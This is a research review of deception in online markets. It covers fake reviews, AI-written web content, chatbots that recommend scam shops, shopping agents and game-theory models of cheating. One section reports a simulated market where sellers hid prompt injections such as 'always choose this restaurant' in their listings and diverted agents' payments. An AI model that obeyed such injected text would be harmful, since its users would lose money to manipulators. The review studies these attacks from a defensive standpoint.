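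The draft's simulations suggest that if Amazon quietly removed every fake review while shoppers remained as suspicious as before, its revenue would fall by about 0.8% from its present level. If trust then returned, revenue would be about 1% higher than it is now. Amazon would therefore have to lose money first, without knowing how long shoppers would take to notice that the ratings had improved. It would earn the most if the fake reviews stayed and everyone believed them, but that would be unlikely to last because customers would keep receiving disappointing products.

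A platform with these incentives also has a reason to advertise its enforcement, because shoppers who hear about it may trust the ratings more even if many fakes remain.

### When cheating might leave ratings informative

In a 2006 paper, Chrysanthos Dellarocas argued that manipulation can make ratings more informative. If the best sellers buy the most reviews, better products still get higher ratings, and the gap between them and worse products widens. As Gandhi and colleagues summarise the argument, this happens when demand is convex in the rating, meaning that each further step up the scale adds more sales than the last. Good sellers then gain the most from buying reviews because their ratings are already higher.

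A fake five-star review raises a low average rating more than a high one. It raises an average of *R* over *n* reviews by (5 − *R*)/(*n* + 1). With 100 reviews, that is 0.015 stars for a product at 3.5 but only 0.005 for one at 4.5. If both products earn the same from a sale, the better one gains more from a fake only if the same rise in rating adds over three times as many sales at 4.5 as at 3.5. Gandhi and colleagues think demand may well be convex, meaning that the same rise adds more sales at higher ratings, because ratings influence search results.

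On Amazon, however, the sellers who bought reviews mostly had worse products. Li, Tadelis and Zhou studied a scheme on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, that rewards customers for leaving reviews, and found that good sellers did join. Customers in such schemes get the same reward for a bad review as for a good one, so a seller with a poor product has little reason to join.

Dellarocas also assumes that buyers anticipate the manipulation and correct for it. Knapp's *Fake reviews and naive consumers* analyses a market where some buyers do not know about fake reviews. In that market, fake reviews blend in with real ones and persuade people. Making more buyers aware of the fakes has opposite effects on aware and naive buyers, so a public warning can leave one group worse off.

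### What removals leave behind

The review site Trustpilot (2026) announced in November that it had removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. That was more than one in ten of the reviews it received (NewsIreland.EU, *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews*, 2026). It had removed 4.5 million in 2024, 90% of them automatically (TechInformed), and 2.2 million in the year covered by its first transparency report (Kelly, *Trustpilot Removed 2.2m Fake Reviews, Report Shows*).

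We can't tell from these figures how many fakes remain. If Trustpilot caught 90% of them, it missed about 0.9 million, and a little over 1% of the reviews it published were fake. If it caught half, it missed 7.8 million, and the share was at least 11%. The rise since 2024 could be due to more fakes, better detection or more reviews of every kind.

Businesses on Google Maps lose 1.95% of their new reviews within seven days (Rijo, 2026, *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*). A low removal rate may mean there are few fakes or that Google finds few of them. Some of the deleted reviews may also have been honest. In April, Google adopted a rule on reviews that name staff, but these disappeared at almost exactly the same rate as other reviews.

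Which? found fake reviews that had got through, including one in French that translated as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!" Two different accounts had posted it within two days of each other. Another business scored 4.9 on Trustpilot from 974 reviews, although the site had already attached a warning to it for misleading behaviour. People who had never reviewed anything else wrote 91% of its five-star reviews. Trustpilot removed suspected fakes after Which? contacted it.

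Direct estimates of the share of reviews that are fake vary widely. The Walrus' *Fake Reviews Have Become the Internet's Perfect Crime* cites a 2019 analysis with the detection tool Fakespot that judged 39% of product reviews unreliable, and a 2022 industry analysis that put the share of fakes among electronics reviews at 61%. Such estimates depend on the detector's accuracy, and a review judged unreliable may be careless rather than fake. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Brett Hollenbeck points out that people who write fakes for money take care to make them look authentic. Looking for reviewers shared by many products with purchased reviews works better. In tests, this method was about 86% accurate at identifying such products, though it would miss anyone who used a new account for every review.

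### Reviews written by AI

Language models can write fake reviews and create the new accounts that post them. According to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, the websites that sell fake reviews already coordinate bots as well as people. Nobody has a reliable count of AI-written reviews, and such a count would not measure the number of fakes, because an honest customer may use a chatbot to improve the English in her review.

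AI probably makes less difference to fake reviews on Amazon than on sites that don't require a purchase. In the example above, almost all of the $19 cost of a fake review goes to the product, taxes and fees, so having AI write the text for free saves the seller very little. Where reviewers don't have to buy anything, the account and the writing make up nearly the whole cost, and an AI agent can make both very cheap. The increase in Trustpilot's removals is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

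Better writing may also help cheats less than expected. In Akesson and colleagues' experiment, clumsy fakes worked about as well as polished ones, and the shoppers Gandhi and colleagues surveyed could not recognise fakes from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The number of fakes is a greater worry than their quality. Raising a product with 1,000 honest reviews from 3.5 stars to 4.5 takes 2,000 five-star fakes, which would cost $38,000 at $19 each but only $20 at a cent each.

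Each fake review may also become more valuable. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports Trustpilot research which found that reviews now influence purchases well beyond review sites, because shoppers use AI to research what to buy.

### Has a review site tipped?

None of these studies documents a review site that passed a tipping point. In the 2024 simulations of Amazon, fake reviews and mistrust together reduced total units sold by only 0.3%. Trustpilot removed more fake reviews in 2024 than the year before, yet it was receiving record volumes of content. Users have apparently tolerated a good deal of deception without leaving.

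One reason is that a fake review usually does its victim little harm. A shopper who pays $25 for an overrated gadget still has the gadget and can often return it. Her break-even share *d*\* is therefore fairly high, though it would be much lower for someone choosing a surgeon or a builder, whose failures do far more harm.

Sellers also have some reasons not to buy fake reviews. Only about half of the honest products in the 2024 draft would earn back the cost of one fake review within two years, so many honest sellers have no strong financial reason to copy their rivals. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) also reports a George Mason University study which suggests that buying positive reviews can damage a business's reputation.

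However, the simulations could not have shown the kind of collapse Akerlof described, because they kept the same products on sale throughout. An honest seller who loses 4.4% of sales and has to cut prices may decide to close. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow sellers for years and record which ones leave.

A rating can also fail in one part of a site while the rest of the site keeps working. Among the products in the Amazon study, the average rating no longer helped shoppers tell honest sellers from those who bought reviews, so by the definition used here the signal had collapsed for that comparison. Shoppers kept buying, and many probably never learned that a better product was on the same page.

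## How search engines and AI assistants change what users meet

Whoever ranks a shop's products influences how many deceptive ones customers see. Search engines, music services and AI assistants that select and summarise a few web pages similarly influence how much deceptive content their users see.

Much of the evidence about these systems consists of counts of AI-made material, which is easier to detect than deception. But AI-made web pages, songs, job proposals and reviews are not necessarily deceptive.

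Let *r* be the number of times users see an average deceptive item for each time they see an average honest one. The supply share *d* and the exposure share *e* are then related by

*e* / (1 − *e*) = *r* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

For a filter, *r* is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is below 1 if the filter is useful. For a ranking, *r* can be above 1, because deceivers can design their pages to rank well. An *r* of 1/10 reduces a supply share of 50% to an exposure share of about 9%, and an *r* of 10 raises a supply share of only 1% to about 9% as well.

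### Songs that few people play

The music-streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer labels the ones it detects and leaves them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Their share of streams has stayed low as uploads have grown. *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (The Star, 2026) reported the same 1 to 3% in April, when AI uploads had risen from 10,000 to 75,000 a day in just over a year.

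If AI tracks are half of the supply and 2% of what people play, *r* is about 1/49. But this overstates the effect of Deezer's ranking, because it compares new uploads with all listening, and people play a lot of old songs. If a fifth of all streams went to recent uploads (an invented figure) and listeners played every recent track equally often, AI tracks would get about 10% of streams. Deezer's measures and its listeners' tastes would then together account for a fall from 10% to 2%, not from 50% to 2%.

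The count also depends on Deezer's detector. The company's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that it recognised only songs made with certain tools (Michigan Public, 2025). Deezer says it has since made the detector more general, but any AI track it misses counts as human music and can still appear in recommendations.

Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, someone typically uploads tracks and has automated accounts play them to collect royalties. If 85% of these streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music makes up only about 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams. The deceptive agents here are the automated accounts, which pose as listeners rather than deceive them, and take money that would otherwise go to musicians. Leaving a track out of recommendations does little to stop these accounts, since a program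 can play it without a recommendation. Deezer therefore also withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects.

Listeners seem to underestimate how much AI music they have. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries and found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and one track among thousands is very little exposure. Still, listening more carefully would probably not correct the mistake, because 97% of people in Deezer's 2025 survey could not tell AI songs from a real one in a blind test.

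### How much of the web AI writes

In 2022 the European police agency Europol published an estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The true share is much lower, though researchers disagree about how much. Three recent estimates rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on programs that use a text's style to predict whether a language model wrote it.

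In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate, that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text AI had written or edited. They examined 5.1 million pages in many languages, collected since 2019. To correct for the mistakes of AI-text detectors, they measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when AI had written hardly anything, and used texts of known origin to measure how much AI writing the detectors missed. The share has lately been rising by about eight percentage points a year.

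The Pew Research Center put the figure at 10% for English-language pages in July 2026, after running a detector called Open Pangram on almost half a million pages (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). Visokay's team used the same detector, along with a second one for English, and found that AI text is more common in English than in other languages, so neither the detector nor the language explains why Pew's figure is lower. A likelier reason is that Pew counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship and did not correct for the detector's errors.

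The highest figure, about 50%, comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a company that advises businesses on how to appear in AI search. Graphite counted only newly published articles and found that the share had hardly changed since early 2025. It sampled 55,400 English-language web addresses and used three detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The web also contains decades of older pages, so the share across the whole web could be much lower. Pew also found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release.

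These figures suggest which pages a ranking is likely to favour, though none of them measures how much of the supply is deceptive. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, which scores a site highly if many other high-scoring sites link to it. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the highest-scoring sites and 27.5% of pages on the lowest-scoring. A search engine that favours well-linked sites will therefore tend to show a smaller share of AI text than the web contains.

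Earlier figures from Graphite, reported by Monica Attard of the Australian university UTS (2026), fit this. Only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results were AI-generated, and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity retrieved. But Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* found a much higher share among the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to about a thousand questions, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 18%, because the later study also counted pages of mixed authorship and asked mostly for comparisons of products, businesses and people. In June, AI text appeared in 46% of the pages cited for such comparisons and 28% of those cited for more general questions. Marketers have the most to gain from comparisons, so ranking may reduce the AI-written share least there.

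### Adding AI pages to search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how a ranking changes when only the supply of pages changes, which none of these surveys shows. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and used Google to find ten web pages for each. Then they added AI-written pages one at a time, up to twenty per question, raising the AI-written share of the supply from zero to 67%. After each addition, a ranker chose the ten best pages and a language model answered the question from them.

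Yu and colleagues made the AI pages in two ways. For the polished pages, which were not deceptive, a small language model merged several of the original pages into one article and worked in distinctive keywords from them. For the misleading pages, the model wrote an engaging article without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones.

They also compared two rankers. One, BM25, scores a page by how often it contains the question's words, with rare words counting for more. The other was a language model that scored each page by how well it fitted the question. The table shows the AI-written share of the ten pages each ranker chose.

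| AI share of supply | Polished, keyword ranker | Polished, language-model ranker | Misleading, keyword ranker | Misleading, language-model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

Both rankers increased the share of polished pages and reduced the share of misleading ones. At a supply share of 50%, the keyword ranker had an *r* of about 2.1 for polished pages and 0.3 for misleading ones. The figures show no apparent tipping point for deception, since the keyword ranker showed fewer misleading pages at 67% than at 50%.

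Adding AI pages barely changed the accuracy of the answers. Without any AI pages, 68% were correct. When polished pages made up 67% of the supply, 68% were correct under the keyword ranker and 70% under the language-model ranker. Misleading pages lowered accuracy to 66% under the keyword ranker, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of harm. But accuracy also fell by almost two points at one stage when the language-model ranker was showing practically no misleading pages, so a change of this size may be due to chance. The answering model also largely avoided misleading pages, which never made up more than 0.5% of the pages it cited.

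The experiment may overstate how easy deception is to stop. The writer of the misleading pages had not seen the originals, so the misleading pages may have fitted the questions less well. The language-model ranker could have rejected them for that reason, without detecting any false facts. A more capable deceiver would take a polished page, the kind both rankers favoured, and change one number in it. Yu and colleagues did not test such pages, and they acknowledge that their simulation did not include expert attempts to manipulate the ranking.

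### Ten pages with one source

Accuracy held up with polished pages partly because 67% of them contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the pages from Google. Readers who wanted one good answer were no worse off when polished pages took over the results, but they could no longer check one source against another, because the pages were rewrites of the same few originals.

Accuracy doesn't measure this loss. Suppose three pages each state the safe dose of a medicine, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. A reader who checks one page is right 80% of the time, whether or not the pages were researched independently. If they were, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time, so a careful reader who compares them will usually notice a disagreement when any is wrong. If all three are rewrites of one page, they are all wrong 20% of the time, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error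 because they agree. Someone who wants to spread a false dose then only has to corrupt the page that the others copy.

The original pages also stayed in the experiment throughout. On the real web, people who do original research may stop publishing it if rewrites take their readers. More and more copies would then be based on fewer originals. This loop resembles the departure of honest sellers, but it could happen without anyone being dishonest.

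Graphite simulated another loop, in which a model reads pages based on its own earlier answers. The company's researchers asked a model the same question ten times, giving it real web pages as references. They turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the pages with it, and repeated the process. When they asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, the first ten answers differed. After five rounds, all ten named the same people. Across 1,528 simulations with 1,019 questions, 80% ended with practically the same answer every time. This did not happen without the model's own articles.

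A single article was often enough to start the convergence, because the models cited pages based on their own answers more often than other pages of similar quality. Different streamers survived in different runs of the simulation, so chance had a large influence on the final answer. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reports that companies already publish rankings that favour their own products in the hope that chatbots will cite them. A firm that published such a page early might influence the answers for a long time.

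But real search may not behave like this. The simulation left out the new pages that people keep publishing, and in two of its three versions the researchers gave the model the AI articles directly instead of letting a search tool choose. Graphite also has a commercial interest in the subject. And for a question such as what time a shop closes, users want ten identical answers.

### Fake shops in chatbot answers

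A company called Podqi counted deceptive websites directly by asking three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real retailers, posed as shops that had closed, or sold knockoffs.

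Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. A search engine might show the same site in a list, but a chatbot that recommends it also gives the user a reason to trust it.

The percentages are shares of answers, not of the sites that users saw. For example, if every answer named five shops and 15% of answers included one fake, the exposure share would be 3%. Podqi's questions about regional websites were more likely than its other questions to bring up risky sites, so ordinary shopping questions may be safer. But small brands fared worst, perhaps because they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes. A customer of a small shoemaker may therefore face a much higher exposure share than a customer of a famous one, even if both use the same chatbot.

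### AI agents as buyers

A person who gets a bad recommendation can still look at the shop and decide against it, but not if an AI agent also does the buying. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers and their co-authors, describes a simulated market where agents bought meals or building services for customers from agents that represented businesses. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

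In one set of tests, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They made up awards or happy customers, or claimed that rivals' food was contaminated. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding a command to the AI, such as "always choose this restaurant", in text that the AI is supposed to treat as information.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest prompt injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulators. Even invented awards and popularity worked on the two small models. A customer's risk from the same deceptive sellers could therefore range from quite low to losing every payment, depending on the model the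 customer used. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the differences now matters more than the ranking.

All the models were biased towards the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some conditions. This bias may be harmless when the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues warn that it would reward businesses more for answering quickly than for improving what they sell.

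Deceptive sellers could exploit this without any false awards. As an invented example, suppose a buyer's agent contacts ten sellers, one of them deceptive, and accepts the first offer 80% of the time. If the deceptive seller always answers first, it gets 80% of the purchases despite being only 10% of the supply. An honest seller who has to check whether the goods are in stock will usually answer more slowly than a deceptive seller with no stock to check.

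When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results agents received from three to 100, the total benefit to customers in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which they ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. A party that floods a market with listings might therefore harm buyers even if nobody chooses those listings.

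Agents also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that when the payment company Visa tested AI agents on tasks such as buying a television, the agents failed nearly half the time. A user who receives the wrong laptop may not know whether her agent made a mistake or a seller tricked it, so she may blame an honest seller or excuse a dishonest one.

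### When millions of buyers share a weakness

The nine models in Manic's shopping test bought the fake deal 37% of the time on average, but Claude Opus never did. If every model made the same number of shopping trips, the other eight must have averaged about 42%. The 37% average therefore doesn't describe users whose agents run on Claude Opus or typical users of the other models.

We can treat such an agent as a last filter between the user and the seller. If it refuses 63% of fake deals and never refuses an honest one, a user who can tolerate fakes in 10% of her purchases can accept them in about 23% of the deals her agent considers. That is a small improvement on 10%. An agent that never bought a fake would allow almost any share, but success against one obvious fake is weak evidence that a model would recognise a subtle one. The model might also be too suspicious of honest sellers, as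 the trained buyer in the simulated car market was.

An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 37% chance of falling for a trick, independently of one another. The number of victims will almost always be between 320 and 420. If all 1,000 instead use the same model, and the trick has a 37% chance of working on it, the expected number of victims is still 370, but the actual number is either 1,000 or none. Real models fall between these extremes, because the same model can answer differently on different trips.

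A shared weakness also makes deception easier to plan. A swindler who targets people has to try his trick on them, and some will complain. One who targets a widely used model can test thousands of versions on his own copy or account, publish only the one that works, and reach everyone who relies on that model at once. The share of purchases going to fakes could then jump within a day, even if their share of supply barely changes.

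Software updates could have a similar effect. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that AI shopping agents concentrated their purchases on a few products, and that different models favoured different ones. It also found that a new version of a model could shift market shares among sellers. An honest seller might lose most of her customers overnight without changing anything. An update can also remove a weakness for every user at once, which no warning to human shoppers could do.

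A second model could check each purchase before the agent pays, but it would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the agent. That is likely, since many models are trained on much the same text.

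## When cheating spreads among honest agents

Honest agents can turn dishonest, but the limits so far mostly assume that they either stay honest or leave the market. Sellers in the 1986 market experiments switched to bad goods because those were more profitable, and AI agents can change at least as easily. An operator who sees that dishonest agents earn more can rewrite his own agent's instructions in a minute, and agents that read one another's work may learn to cheat without his help.

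Evolutionary game theory models this process by tracking the share of participants who use each strategy. It assumes that strategies that earn more spread at the expense of those that earn less. In biology, strategies spread because successful animals have more offspring, but among traders or programs they can spread through copying alone.

### The donation game

In the donation game, two participants each choose whether to help the other. A participant who helps loses *c* and gives the partner *b*, which is larger than *c*. For two traders, *c* might be the cost of sending the goods as promised and *b* the value of receiving them. If both help, each gains *b* − *c*. If only one helps, the helper loses *c* and the cheat gains *b*. If neither helps, both get nothing.

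Suppose agents meet partners at random and never meet the same one twice. If a share *x* of them help, and being helped is worth *b*, every agent receives *bx* on average, whether or not it helps. Helping lowers an agent's own payoff by *c*, so cheaters always do better by *c*. If agents copy those with higher payoffs, helpers eventually disappear even if only one agent in a thousand cheats at first, and everyone's payoff falls to zero.

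Honesty can survive only if cheats lose something later. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the payoffs when partners meet repeatedly and when they know each other's reputations. These payoffs determine the share of cheats a system can tolerate.

### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose each pair deals *m* times on average. A reciprocator helps in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two reciprocators always help each other, so each earns *m*(*b* − *c*). Against an agent that always cheats, a reciprocator loses *c* in the first round and then stops helping, so the cheater gains *b* only once.

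If reciprocators make up a share *x* of the participants, they earn *xm*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *x*)*c* on average, and cheats earn *xb*. Reciprocators therefore do better, and spread, when

*x* > *c* / [(*m* − 1)(*b* − *c*)].

These examples use invented values of *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. With an average of ten rounds (*m* = 10), reciprocators need a share of only 1/18, so the system can tolerate about 94% cheats. With two rounds, it can tolerate 50%. With 1.2 rounds, most partners never meet again, and the system can't tolerate any cheats. A cheat who can return under a new name makes every deal a first round, which pushes *m* towards one.

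This limit is a tipping point. With two rounds and 49% cheats, reciprocators earn 1.55 and cheats 1.53, so honesty spreads until the cheats are gone. At 51%, reciprocators earn 1.45 and cheats 1.47, so cheating spreads until nobody helps. Honesty would decline slowly at first, because the difference in earnings is small, but by the time 75% cheat, cheats earn three times as much as reciprocators.

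When 51% of participants cheat, honest participants are still much better off than if they left. Their break-even share of cheats, *d*\*, is 80%, but cheating becomes the better choice for them at a much lower share.

Recovery is also harder than in the invented marketplace of 900 honest sellers. Nowak notes that constant cheating is always stable, because a single reciprocator among cheats only loses. In the two-round example, half the participants would have to become honest at about the same time before honesty became the better strategy again.

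### Reputation among strangers

Strangers who deal only once can still reward honesty if each knows how the other has treated people before. This is called indirect reciprocity, because the person who repays a favour is not the one who received it.

In Nowak's model, honest participants help everyone except those they know to be cheats. They recognise a cheat with probability *q* and never mistake an honest partner for one. If their share is *x*, they earn *x*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *x*)*c*(1 − *q*), while cheats, who get help only when nobody recognises them, earn *xb*(1 − *q*). Honesty spreads when

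*x* > *c*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(*b* − *c*)].

Honest participants can resist even a few cheats only if the right-hand side is below one, so *q* must exceed *c*/*b*. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998) had already stated this condition. Nowak also shows that the two models are equivalent when *q* equals the probability of another round with the same partner, so one table covers both, again with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

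| Chance of recognising a cheat | Equivalent average number of rounds | Share of cheats the system can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 25% |
| 1/3 or less | 1.5 or fewer | none |

A drop in recognition reduces the share of cheats a system can tolerate, and the reduction is larger when recognition is already poor. A fall in *q* from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers that share by about 7 percentage points, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by 25. The share also depends on the value of help. At a *q* of 0.8, a system can tolerate 87.5% cheats if help is worth 3, but only 50% if help is worth 1.5.

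The formula behind these limits fits best where cheating is free and others can easily copy it. It fits Amazon less well, because sellers there have to pay for fake reviews, whereas a cheat in the donation game saves the cost of helping. Amazon shoppers' *q* for bought reviews was close to zero, so the formula would wrongly predict that every seller there should by now be cheating.

### Disagreement about who is honest

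The formula also assumes everyone agrees on who cheats. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she has heard that he cheats. Carl thinks well of Bob, so he concludes that Ann is the cheat and refuses to help her. Ann's friends now think badly of Carl. One mistake about Bob has led to two more disputes, even though everyone involved follows the same rule.

Earlier research identified eight rules for judging others, known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable when all opinions are public. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found that most of these rules stop being stable when people form private opinions and sometimes misread what they see. Even when a rule remained stable, cooperation could drop considerably.

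More finely graded opinions help sustain cooperation. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a running score that each observation moves up or down by one, so a single misreading seldom turns a good reputation into a bad one. With 10% of observations wrong, four of the eight rules kept cooperation well above 75%. A central rating system, such as eBay's, can avoid disagreements about reputation by showing everyone the same score, but an error in that score misleads everyone.

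Language-model agents seem to have similar trouble with simple labels. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents exchanged gossip in ordinary language, and in some tests the experimenters replaced the gossip with a 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no shared convention about what the digits meant. Even with a convention, several models cooperated less than they had with gossip. Models may also apply different standards for what deserves a good reputation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, announcing a July 2026 seminar by Fernando Santos, summarises his finding that these standards vary widely, both between models and within the same model. A market with several kinds of agent might therefore have a lower *q* than a market with only one kind, even if no agent lies.

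### Lies about reputation

Honest mistakes are random, but a liar can mislead people every time. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, start from a measure of how well people can tell good participants from bad ones. If a share *μ* of reputations is wrong, the measure is

*q* = 1 − 2*μ*.

When half of all reputations are wrong, *q* is zero, because a good reputation then provides no information. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *q* has to exceed a third, so fewer than a third of reputations can be wrong.

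The researchers then simulated a population whose members learned about third parties by asking one another. At the start, 80% reported honestly and 80% followed a cooperative strategy, and both behaviours could spread or die out. The researchers tried four rules for judging others, with 1,700 runs for each. Cooperation survived 10,000 generations in under 3% of all runs, ranging from 96 runs under the best rule to none under the worst. Starting with 90% instead of 80% raised the overall rate only to about 3%. Some of the failures are weak evidence, because the runs included values of *b* barely above *c*, where cooperation is fragile anyway.

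But the main cause does not depend on the starting share. People could benefit from a reputation for helping others, but they gained nothing by reporting honestly, so the amount of honest reporting rose and fell by chance until reputations became useless. These simulations therefore don't show that a system can tolerate 20% liars. If nobody gains from telling the truth about others, a system may also fail with fewer liars, but later.

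Cheats can also learn to hide. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) uses a simple model to show that when people help only those who seem cooperative, cheats benefit from seeming cooperative. Deceivers who weaken the detection of cheats then spread, so an operator can't measure *q* once and assume it stays the same. If *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example above, a market with 60% cheats collapses instead of recovering, even with no new cheats.

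### Cheats that never learn

In the models described so far, cheats who earn less than honest participants disappear. But a swindler's software can keep running the same script no matter how little it earns, moving to new accounts whenever a platform closes the old ones.

Suppose that *q* is 0.5, so the limit is 50%, and that such permanent cheats make up 40% of participants. Everyone else still earns more by being honest. But if another 11% of participants try cheating for a while, the share of cheats passes 50% and the rest start cheating too. The operator might then remove all the permanent cheats and still have a market in which everybody cheats.

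*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models strangers who meet at random and see a few of each other's past actions. Almost everyone does what pays best in the long run, but a small fraction of agents follow fixed behaviour whether or not it pays. In some earlier theories, cooperation was sustained by contagion. Anyone who was cheated would cheat their next partner, and the threat of a general breakdown kept everybody honest. Heller and Mohlin prove that even a small fraction of fixed agents makes this fail, because somebody is always setting off the breakdown.

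Whether cooperation can last depends on whether the extra gain from cheating is larger against an honest partner or against another cheat. If it is larger against an honest partner, the only stable outcome is that every agent that can adapt cheats, because agents then have the most reason to cheat partners with the best records, and a good record is no longer worth having. Many frauds probably fit this case, because a swindler can take more from someone who has trusted him. If the extra gain is larger against another cheat, cooperation can last, with agents helping anyone with a clean record, refusing anyone they have seen cheat at least twice, and sometimes refusing after a single offence.

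The donation game falls exactly between these cases, because a cheat saves *c* whoever the partner is. Heller and Mohlin's theorem on the failure of cooperation excludes this game, so the percentages in the table still hold. But they depend on the saving being the same with every partner, which will seldom be true in real trade.

Heller and Mohlin also consider observers who can see that a deal ended in a dispute but not who was to blame, a common situation in online trade. Cooperation can then last only if a cheat gains less than half of what the victim loses. In the donation game, this means *b* must be more than twice *c*. If cheats gained more than that, people could deter them only by refusing more than half of the partners they had seen in a dispute. Many of those partners would be victims, and refusing them would create further disputes, which would lead to more refusals until almost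 everybody cheated.

### Small circles and large markets

Random meetings with strangers are the worst case for honesty. If each participant deals only with a fixed set of *k* neighbours and copies the successful ones, helpers can form clusters and benefit mainly one another. Nowak's approximate rule is that helpers win if *b*/*c* exceeds *k*, even though they help everyone and remember nothing. Above that ratio, honesty spreads from any starting share, so the model has no tipping point.

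With four neighbours, help must be worth more than four times what the helper gives up, which seems realistic for colleagues or villagers. With 200 trading partners, it must be worth more than 200 times what the helper gives up, which is true of few purchases. So the rule offers little protection to a large open marketplace.

Concern for one's reputation in a small group can also undermine cooperation in a larger one. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) find this under a range of realistic conditions in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, which extends the standard models to people who belong to several groups at once. The fraudsters on the simulated social network who vouched for one another's scams would have had good reputations with one another.

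### Adding honest agents

An operator can create honest accounts as easily as a swindler can create false ones. Whether this helps depends on if honesty is the better choice once enough others are honest. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) simulates populations in which some members always cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, which includes the one-round donation game, these members did not trigger widespread cooperation. But in the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if enough others do it, having about 15% of the population always cooperate was enough to move everyone else from almost no cooperation to full cooperation.

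Reputation turns the donation game into a kind of stag hunt, in which honesty is the better strategy once enough participants are honest. If *q* is 0.8, a market in which everyone cheats would return to honesty once 12.5% of participants were honest and refused to help known cheats. An operator might supply these participants by running its own agents. Those agents would also have to refuse known cheats, because agents that helped everyone would help the cheats too.

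Other models support the idea. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* finds that cooperation rises across a whole population when a small fraction of its members are AI agents that help only partners in good standing. Pires and Santos (2025) extend this result to private opinions, using a single AI agent that never changes its strategy. Limited contact with this agent is enough for people to recognise when someone has refused help for a good reason, which prevents quarrels like the one between Ann and Carl.

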